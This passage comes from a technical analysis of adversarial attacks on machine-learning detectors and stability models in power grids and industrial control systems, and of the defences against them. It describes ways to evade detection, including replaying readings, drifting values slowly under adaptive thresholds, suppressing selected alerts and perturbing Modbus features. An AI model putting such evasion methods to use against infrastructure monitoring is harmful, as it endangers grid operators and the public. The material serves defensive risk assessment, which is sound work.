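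- The attacker can train a substitute on similar traffic. The example they review assumes access to half of the target's training data, which they consider unrealistic for an outsider.

The objection to the substitute applies to the Brno and Linköping study too, though less strongly, because an insider might have such data.

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining would spoil an attack. They trained three detectors on a public data set of network traffic from 2018, retrained them each day on a mixture of old and new data, and attacked them with perturbations based on the model from the first day. The attacker knew everything about that model and could edit features directly. They chose this generous assumption to see whether simple retraining would help even against a very strong attacker.

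The table shows the percentage of malicious traffic that each detector caught under PGD.

| Detector | Before the attack | Attack on the same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining helped, but after two days the fully connected network still missed about one attack in seven, which may be enough for an intruder who needs to get through only once.

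The convolutional network's results show how accuracy can mislead. PGD reduced its accuracy to 58.4 per cent on the first day, but the network still caught 92 per cent of the malicious traffic, so the attack would have done very little to help an intruder hide. Most of the errors were false alarms, because the researchers had perturbed the harmless traffic as well.

It is also unclear how much retraining helps. In the Nanyang experiments, perturbations often also worked against a separately trained stability model, so retraining might not disrupt such an attack much if the training data changed little from day to day. elShehaby and Matrawy say only that retraining may limit some attacks, and they note that an update can also make a model vulnerable to inputs it previously handled correctly.

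The same two researchers tested about 2,200 model configurations for *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*. Again the attacker had full knowledge of the model and could edit its features. Networks with more layers were easier to fool on average, and networks with more features generally were too. With a large perturbation (ε = 0.5), attacks succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time against a network with one hidden layer and 30 features, but more than half the time against deeper networks that the researchers had trained to resist them.

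Part of the small network's advantage may not carry over to other attacks. The paper attributes the benefit of its activation function (the rule that determines each unit's output) to gradient masking, which makes it hard for the attacker to calculate which changes would help. But an attacker who tries random changes does not need that calculation.

### Where the two positions disagree

The Brno and Linköping work assumes an insider attacking a detector that relies mostly on electrical measurements. elShehaby and Matrawy mainly describe an outsider who has to get working packets past a detector that gives no feedback. Their conclusion is convincing for that outsider, and it is consistent with the fact that practitioners have not found attackers who compute gradients. But much of their argument is about packets and does not apply to someone who can falsify sensor readings.

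The paper does consider a more powerful attacker, one who controls the detection system well enough to submit inputs and see the answers. It argues that this attacker would simply use trial and error, and that with "that much power" the problem is no longer one of adversarial machine learning. The paper is right that this attacker does not need gradients. But someone who tries variations until the alarm stops is still fooling the model, and the operator still has an undetected intruder. The argument shows only that a particular technique is unnecessary, so attackers may still bother to evade the detector.

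### How explanation tools help an attacker

An operator who receives an alarm may want to know what caused it. Explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. A 2026 dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which includes the survey of grid attacks by Sánchez and colleagues, examines how attackers could use these tools. It argues that European transparency rules may give more people access to explanations, including outside auditors and the companies that install the systems.

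In one experiment, the researchers attacked a detector for Modbus TCP, a common industrial protocol with no built-in encryption or authentication. The traffic ran between a simulated solar plant and its controller in the Karlsruhe testbed. Of the detector's six features, the register address and the message length mattered most to both of its classifiers. The researchers changed these two features in records of real attacks, the address by up to 59 per cent of its normal range and the length by up to 40 per cent.

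| Attack | Classifier | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding the controller | Support vector machine | 94.8% | 0% |
| Flooding the controller | Random forest | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Altering data in transit | Support vector machine | 88.9% | 0% |
| Altering data in transit | Random forest | 88.9% | 100% |

The same kind of change that hid the altered data from the support vector machine made the random forest catch every case. An operator who ran both classifiers and investigated an alarm from either would still have found that attack.

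This was a feature-space attack, and the features chosen make it hard to carry out on a real network. The register address specifies which value the controller should read or write. If an attacker changes it to make the message look harmless, the message may reach the wrong register or the controller may reject it. The dissertation acknowledges that a working attack would have to respect such rules.

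SHAP did identify the right target. When the researchers applied the same perturbation to every pair of features, changing the address and message length did the most damage. But six features make only 15 pairs, and an attacker with a copy of the model could test them all in moments. Explanations would save much more work on a model with hundreds of inputs.

Sánchez and colleagues also used explanations to choose which features to corrupt in a model's training data. The results were mixed:

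- For a detector of attacks on digital voltage and current measurements, the number of attacks that passed as normal rose from 81 to 97 when the researchers corrupted eight features at random. It rose to 194 when they chose the eight with SHAP.
- For a detector on another substation protocol, no attack passed as normal, whichever features they corrupted.
- For a model that classifies disturbances in the power supply, corrupting 160 random features caused about as many of the intended errors as corrupting 160 chosen with SHAP. Combining two explanation methods let them corrupt only 43 features and raise the number of errors from 26 to 276, while overall accuracy fell by only 1.1 points.

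On the power-supply model, explanations helped more to hide the attack than to strengthen it, though the 276 errors are an average over runs that varied widely. The attacker in the Modbus experiment also had perfect knowledge of the system and could have generated the explanations without the operator's help. The experiments therefore show that explanations help an attacker who already has the model, but they are weaker evidence of what an outsider could do with a leaked explanation report.

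### Cheaper ways to avoid detection

Fooling a detector can help an attacker carry out a direct attack, but it is a poor choice if the attacker has an easier way to stay hidden, as may be the case. The test of dominance still applies, but the assessor has to compare ways of staying hidden.

**Replay** is the simplest method for an attacker who controls nearly all the readings, as malware on a plant's controllers might. It requires no substitute model. An attacker who controls fewer readings may set off the alarms the replay was meant to prevent. Even a full replay can fail if operators deliberately change something, such as a pump's speed, and the recorded readings do not show the change.

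An attacker can sometimes evade a detector that adapts to recent data by changing readings slowly. Suppose the alarm goes off when a reading is more than 3 per cent above its average over the previous seven days. An attacker who increases the reading by 0.5 per cent a day stays about 2 per cent above that average, and after 30 days has raised the reading by 16 per cent. Daily retraining could help this attacker if the model learns to accept the drift as normal. A fixed limit would eventually catch the drift, and the method does not work for damage that has to happen suddenly.

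**Disabling the alarm** resembles overwriting a stability model's verdict. An intruder who controls the detector's server, or the link that carries its alerts, can suppress the alerts without altering any input. But a detector that stops working may prompt an investigation, so Sánchez and colleagues argue that an attacker benefits from leaving it running. An intruder with enough access could delete only selected alerts, so that the detector still appears to work. An intruder could also cause so many false alarms that staff turn the detector off, though this draws attention to it first.

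An intruder may also be able to avoid behaving unusually. Someone using an operator's workstation and password can send commands in the normal format from the expected computer. A detector might still flag commands sent at an odd time or in an odd order, but the intruder can reduce that risk by copying the operator's habits, which takes patience but no machine learning.

Given these alternatives, computed perturbations make most sense for an attacker who controls some, but not nearly all, of a plant's readings, cannot reach the detector or its alerts, and needs to stay hidden for days. A contractor who maintains the sensors in one part of a waterworks could be in that position. Replay would probably backfire for such a person, and the attacks that Erba and Taormina demonstrated would be an advantage.

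## From a wrong output to damage and defence

After judging how credible an attack is, an operator must decide how to respond. The options include retraining the model to be harder to fool, guarding the readings more closely, relying on other equipment to limit the harm, and accepting the risk. The choice depends on the attack's credibility, the damage a wrong output would cause, and the drawbacks of each defence when there is no attack.

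### Protective equipment and predicted blackouts

Studies of attacks on grid models usually don't examine what happens after the model gives a wrong output. Song and colleagues, for example, measured how often the stability model misclassified a voltage trajectory, but did not simulate what the grid would do next. Protective equipment might contain the disturbance regardless of the model's output.

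Researchers have debated this step most openly in the case of an attack that involves no learned model. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) describes an attacker who controls many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switches them all on at once. The attacker needs no access to the grid's control systems. False energy prices sent to learned heating controllers could have a similar effect. If 100,000 homes each switched on a 1.5-kilowatt heater, demand would rise by 150 megawatts.

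A sudden rise in demand can bring down a grid in two ways. Generators slow down when demand exceeds supply, so the grid's frequency drops, and relays disconnect the generators if it drops too far. Soltan and colleagues found that a 30 per cent rise was enough to disconnect every generator in a nine-bus model that roughly represents the grid of the western United States. After a smaller rise, the generators automatically produce more power within seconds, but the operator cannot choose which lines carry the extra power. An overloaded line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, and those may overload in turn.

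Soltan and colleagues simulated such cascades using data on the Polish grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008.

| Data | Rise in demand | Lines that failed | Demand that lost power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2004 | 1% | 1 | None |
| Summer 2004 | 10% | 11 | 46% |
| Summer 2008 | 1% | 263 | 86% |

In 2008, a 1 per cent rise was 210 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 210,000 air conditioners. The same rise had almost no effect on the 2004 grid. Soltan and colleagues suggest that the lines in the 2008 data were closer to their limits before the attack.

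The 86 per cent figure is open to doubt. Operators plan for the loss of any single component, a rule known as the N−1 standard, and the largest generator on a grid may supply 1,000 megawatts. Soltan and colleagues point out that meeting this standard does not guarantee that a grid would survive their attack, because a rise in demand everywhere loads the lines differently from the loss of one generator. But a grid that collapses when demand rises by 1 per cent would struggle to cope with the normal morning rise in demand, so the result may reflect the 2008 data more than the attack. Soltan and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not fully model existing controls, such as disconnecting some customers early to save the rest, and that their cascades may show only the worst case.

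In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) built a simulator that includes the reactions of protective equipment as a cascade develops. One such protection is under-frequency load shedding, in which relays disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency drops, so that demand falls back towards supply before the generators have to disconnect. Huang and colleagues applied the simulator to a large North American interconnection and reached a less alarming conclusion.

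Carnegie Mellon University, in a call for better grid models, says that work after the original study found no effect from a 1 per cent rise and only a minimal impact from a 10 per cent rise. (It gives the original study's figure as 2 per cent, although Soltan and colleagues report the 86 per cent outage at 1 per cent.)

Load shedding replaces a possible national blackout with a smaller power cut that the operator can reverse. This would disappoint an attacker who wanted the blackout but might satisfy one who wanted publicity. Protective equipment can also spread a failure. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line saves that line from damage but shifts its power onto neighbouring lines, which can overload them. An assessor therefore has to simulate the protections, because assuming that they help can be as misleading as leaving them out.

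The disagreement extends beyond appliances. In *Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity*, Singer, Pandey and colleagues (2023) surveyed 18 grid experts, who differed widely on how likely other well-studied threats were and how much harm each would do. Carnegie Mellon lists these threats as false data injection and the takeover of substation breakers or power plants.

Carnegie Mellon attributes the disagreement to inconsistent modelling. Some studies use grids that would not meet the N−1 standard or that have too little reserve. Others let the attacker control every sensor or breaker in a region. Many leave out load shedding or the generators' automatic response, and some that include these get their speed or size wrong. Some errors understate the threat rather than exaggerate it. Most studies consider only a grid in normal operation, but an attack that such a grid would survive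 might bring down one that has already lost a generator.

The university wants researchers to publish validated grid models that meet the N−1 standard, agree on how to simulate protections, and follow each attack from computer intrusion to physical effect. Such a study would supply the step missing from the Nanyang work.

For the stability model, whether a wrong output leads to a blackout would depend largely on relays at the substations. Many grids have relays that disconnect some customers if the local voltage stays low for too long. These relays do not use the control centre's data, so altering readings on the communication links does not affect them. Interfering with a sensor might, if the relay and the control centre share it. The earlier example of an attacker who waits a year for a dangerous fault gave a 22 per cent chance of a blackout, assuming that every missed collapse causes one.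 If relays prevented 70 per cent of those blackouts, the chance would fall to about 7 per cent.

The relays would not prevent the harm from a false alarm, because that harm comes from the operator's own decision to disconnect customers. On a grid with good local protection, false alarms may therefore deserve more of the defender's attention than their modest damage suggests.

### Retraining the model and cleaning its input

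Song and colleagues tested two common kinds of defence. In adversarial training, the defender adds adversarial examples with the correct answers to the training data, so that the model learns to classify them properly. They hardened one model with 1,000 FGSM examples and another with 1,000 PGD examples. In input cleansing, a second neural network is trained to restore altered voltages to their original values before the stability model receives them. For this they used APE-GAN, which trains the cleansing network against another network that learns to distinguish cleansed data from genuine data.

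They counted a defence as effective if it kept accuracy above 80 per cent against an attack that would otherwise have reduced it to 80 per cent or less. This standard is lenient because a defended model could still be wrong almost one time in five.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|
| Training on FGSM examples | PGD, DeepFool and UAN, if the attacker knows the model |
| Training on PGD examples | DeepFool, if the attacker knows the model |
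| Input cleansing | DeepFool, if the attacker knows the model; FGSM and PGD, if the attacker uses a substitute; UAP and UAN in either case |
| Input cleansing and training on PGD examples | DeepFool, if the attacker knows the model; UAP in either case |

Training on PGD examples worked best. It stopped both universal attacks, which Song and colleagues consider the most credible, and reduced accuracy on unaltered data only from 99.5 to 98.6 per cent.

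DeepFool still brought the hardened model's accuracy down to as little as 1.4 per cent, but that figure is hard to interpret because DeepFool keeps enlarging the perturbation until the classification changes, whereas the other attacks had to stay within a cap or a fixed setting. Hardening could therefore have forced the attacker to make much larger and more conspicuous changes without improving the accuracy figure. A tester could check this by comparing the size of the DeepFool perturbations before and after hardening, but Song and colleagues give the sizes only for the original model.

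Input cleansing seems to have helped the attacker in some cases. When the attacker controlled 15 or 20 buses, the UAP attack hardly affected the undefended model, which stayed about 99 per cent accurate. With cleansing, 36.1 per cent of the altered inputs got through with 15 buses and 49.5 per cent with 20. The defence therefore appears to have reduced the number of buses the attacker needed. Song and colleagues say that cleansing is unpredictable and can disrupt an input. They also found that adding it to the model trained on PGD examples sometimes made that model less accurate under the UAP attack.

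The attackers in these tests knew less about the defences than the word "white-box" implies. In the test of input cleansing, the white-box attacker knew the stability model but ignored the cleansing network when computing the perturbation. Song and colleagues left the network out because they considered designing perturbations to get past it an unsolved problem. The black-box attacker used a substitute model without adversarial training. An attacker who stole the operator's training files might find the adversarial examples among them and could then adversarially train the substitute too.

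### A committee of networks

Because no defence stopped every attack, Song and colleagues proposed an ensemble, a group of networks that each classify the same fault. If the networks disagree too much, the system treats the input as a possible attack and passes it to human experts. Otherwise, it uses the majority's classification.

They measure disagreement by entropy. In the simplest case, where each network casts one vote and q is the share that vote "unstable", the entropy is

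H = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

If all 39 networks agree, H is 0. A vote of 38 to 1 gives 0.12, 30 to 9 gives 0.54, and 20 to 19 gives 0.69, which is almost the maximum. Song and colleagues tried alarm thresholds between 0.1 and 0.65. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also sends more genuine faults to the experts.

They compared four ensembles. Some use a small network for each bus, which receives only that bus's voltage, and others use full-sized networks that receive all 39 voltages. Some also use dropout, which switches off a random fifth of a network's units each time it runs, so the same network can give different answers to the same input. In the table, each ensemble raises false alarms on no more than 8 per cent of unaltered inputs.

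| Ensemble | Attacks detected | Undetected but classified correctly | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small network for each bus, with dropout | 73.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| A small network for each bus, without dropout | 89.6% | 10.3% | 99.9% |
| 40 full-sized networks, trained separately | 99.2% | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| A full-sized network run 40 times with dropout | 11.2% | 80.3% | 91.5% |

Song and colleagues recommend the small networks with dropout, which stopped every attack they tried and gave an answer in less than a millisecond.

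But none of the attacks targeted the ensemble. Song and colleagues computed the perturbations on a single full-sized substitute model and kept those that fooled it. The Carlini–Wagner examples made this way had almost no effect even on the undefended stability model, so their failure against the ensemble is little evidence that the ensemble can stop such attacks.

An attacker who knew about the ensemble would look for a perturbation that changes all the votes together. With control of every bus, the attacker could replay a recorded recovery. Each small network would then receive a genuine stable voltage, so their votes should agree. Nobody has reported trying this, but it needs no gradients and would be an obvious test to run before relying on the defence.

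An attacker with fewer buses would have more trouble. Each small network sees one bus, so someone who controls 20 buses can change at most 20 of the 39 votes. If the other 19 networks correctly vote "unstable", the vote is almost evenly split and the system raises an alarm. Hiding a collapse without an alarm might then require control of nearly every bus instead of about half of them. This is an inference from the design, because Song and colleagues do not report the ensemble's results by number of buses. Forcing an attacker to control more buses would be a more durable benefit than a perfect score against attacks made for a different model.

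The same design makes it easier to disrupt the assessment. At the lowest threshold tested, one dissenting vote raises an alarm, so an attacker who controls a single bus might be able to send every fault to the experts.

### Whether experts could respond in time

Song and colleagues count a detected attack as a success because experts will examine it. The workload would be small, since a false alarm rate of 8 per cent on a grid with 50 faults a year means about four unnecessary reviews. But each review would begin about a second after a fault, when the control centre has only seconds to act. An expert who has to inspect 39 voltage traces and decide whether someone has tampered with them will probably finish after the grid has recovered or collapsed.

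If the experts are too slow, only the attacks that the ensemble classifies correctly by itself count as stopped. The recommended ensemble classifies 26.2 per cent of attacks correctly, and the separately trained networks 0.5 per cent. The ensemble with the lowest total classifies the most correctly, 80.3 per cent, but it also gives a wrong answer without warning for 8.5 per cent.

An operator therefore needs a rule for handling a suspicious input while experts review it. If the system treats the input as a collapse and disconnects customers, an attacker can cause disconnections by triggering alarms. If it treats the input as stable, an attacker can hide a real collapse by triggering one. The operator could also ignore the model until the review is over and rely on the relays at the substations, which would limit what the attacker gains from an alarm. That works only if the relays can handle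 a collapse without the model, and if they can, it is unclear how much the model adds.

Review is more realistic for slower decisions, such as those based on a day-ahead demand forecast.

### When a hardened model is worth its extra errors

A hardened model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the operator has to live with these whether or not anyone attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* has a simple model of this trade-off. It uses five quantities:

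- A is the ordinary model's accuracy when nobody interferes.
- z is the accuracy lost by hardening.
- p is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- cₐ is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. In their equation, the hardened model is wrong about altered inputs exactly as often as about ordinary ones. The expected cost of each prediction is then

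ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

hardened model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The operator breaks even when the two are equal. Cancelling the part they share and moving everything that contains z to one side gives

cₐpA = z[cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

so

z = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

Hardening is worthwhile if it lowers accuracy by less than z. Suppose the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate, an attacker alters one input in a hundred, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Then z is 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095, and a hardened model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate.

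Suppose an attacker alters only one input in a million, but each resulting error costs 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. The top of the fraction is still 0.0095, the bottom is about 1.01, and z is about 0.0094. The rare but very costly attack justifies almost the same loss of accuracy as the common, less costly one. When attacks are rare, the justified loss depends roughly on p multiplied by the cost ratio. A judgement of credibility enters the calculation through p, so an assessor who overestimates p by a factor of ten will accept a loss of accuracy about ten times too large.

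The same value of p also implies different attack rates for different models, depending on how often they run. If one input in a million is an attack, a model that runs once a minute is attacked about every two years, while a stability model that runs only after a fault, 50 times a year, is attacked once every 20,000 years.

In the Nanyang results, training on PGD examples lowered accuracy from 99.5 to 98.6 per cent, so z is 0.009. With equal costs, the break-even p is about 0.9 per cent, or one attack every 2.2 years on a grid with 50 faults a year. The hardened model would make about one extra mistake in that time, so it must prevent at least one to break even. If an error caused by an attacker cost ten times as much, the break-even rate would be one attack every 22 years.

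Errors caused by an attacker may not do more damage than ordinary ones. They do in Raff and colleagues' example of a bad loan, where an honest borrower may repay some of the money but a fraudster has already moved it out of reach. But a missed collapse does the same damage whether or not an attacker caused it, unless the attacker can choose a moment when the grid is under strain. The ratio could still be well above one if most ordinary errors were false alarms that did little damage. In the Nanyang study, all the original model's errors on the validation data were missed collapses, which suggests a ratio close to one. Song and colleagues do not say which kind of error the hardened model added. If the extra errors were false alarms, hardening would be more worthwhile than the formula implies.

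The 0.009 figure also comes from nine trajectories out of 1,000, so a different test set could easily have given a value half or twice as large.

Fixed costs make hardening even harder to justify. If hardening costs D in total and the model makes N predictions over its lifetime, it must save more than D/N per prediction. Raff and colleagues write that hardening can take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The Nanyang model needed only 1,000 extra examples, but an operator would also have to test and approve the new version, and would spread that expense over perhaps 500 faults in ten years.

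Good relays at the substations limit the damage from every missed collapse, whether or not an attacker caused the miss, so they do not change the cost ratio much. They do reduce the benefit of hardening, which makes its fixed costs harder to justify.

Operators can also pay for protection outside the model. In later work on the appliance attack, Soltan and colleagues studied the New England test system, the same 39-bus grid that the Nanyang study uses. They calculated how to run its generators so that no line would overload even if an attacker changed demand at any point by up to 8 per cent. Their better method raised operating costs by at most 2 per cent, which would be a large daily expense for a real grid. They also considered a cheaper policy of tolerating brief overloads, and devised ways to check in advance whether the operator could clear them within minutes.

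### How strong an attacker to prepare for

Nobody can measure p for an attack that has never happened. Some security specialists would therefore avoid estimating it, test the model against the strongest attacker they can simulate, and fix whatever fails. Others would first work out which attacks real attackers can and want to carry out, and spend money only on defending against those.

The older argument for worst-case testing is Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the secret key. Song and colleagues use it to justify letting the attacker see inside the hardened model. A secret design is poor protection because it may leak without the owner noticing, and replacing it afterwards is slow and expensive.

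Attacks also get easier over time, as published programs and AI reduce the skill they require. Utilities keep equipment for decades, so a model installed now may have to withstand attackers whose abilities nobody can forecast. A defence that covers every attack up to a given size makes that forecast unnecessary. Soltan and colleagues observe that an operator who prepares for any change in demand up to a certain limit does not have to estimate how much the attacker knows about the grid.

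The "worst case" has no natural limit, since no model could detect a collapse if the attacker could make every reading look healthy. A tester therefore has to set a limit, such as changes of 0.2 per unit on half the buses, and setting one means adopting a threat model. It is better to base the limit on what attackers can do than to copy a number from an earlier paper.

Worst-case results can also lead operators to put money and time into the wrong defences. An operator who spends a year hardening a stability model against DeepFool has less time to separate the measurement network from the breaker controls, which would probably do more to protect the grid. Song and colleagues worry that indiscriminately carrying over fears from image recognition could hinder useful innovation. Raff and colleagues make a related point by asking whether the attacker has an easier alternative.

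Supporters of worst-case testing can reply that judgements of realism go out of date without anyone noticing. For example, engineers might switch to a model with a shorter data window to gain speed, without considering that this would weaken the Nanyang case against input-specific attacks. Regular reassessment would catch this, but operators do not always do it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what an attacker knows, not what an attacker can reach. An operator cannot take back leaked knowledge but can cut off access by changing a key or removing a compromised router, and an attacker has to gain access and keep it without being discovered. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the model, its training data and its defences, but to base the attacker's access on the operator's actual network. An ensemble tested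 this way would face perturbations designed against it, but only on the buses that someone could plausibly control.

Testing also takes far fewer resources than defending. Running all six Nanyang attacks on a copy of a model takes computing time and an engineer's time, and it puts no customer at risk. An operator can therefore test against attackers who are not credible without then paying to defend against them. The operator should write down the reason for not defending, such as "the control centre rejects late readings", and check that it still holds whenever the network or the model changes.

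### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act falls between the two. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. It names adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks where appropriate. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. A company could therefore justify its choice of defences by analysing how credible each attack is, but it could not ignore adversarial examples just because nobody has yet used one against a grid.

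The article also says that backup or fail-safe plans can contribute to robustness. Falling back on substation relays when a stability model's input looks suspicious might count towards this.

Whether the rules apply depends on what the model does. The Act classes AI as high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A stability model that triggers emergency action would probably qualify, while a day-ahead demand forecast might not. The Act's introductory text says that components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. An intrusion detector could therefore fall outside the high-risk category, even though attackers have a clear reason to fool it.

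These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by field, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the main official guidance, and it is voluntary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published it in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks that AI brings, consider whether a task needs AI at all, set up governance and testing, and maintain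 human oversight and fail-safe measures. When a model has to produce its output within about a second, a person can oversee the choice of fail-safe in advance but can hardly review each decision before it takes effect.
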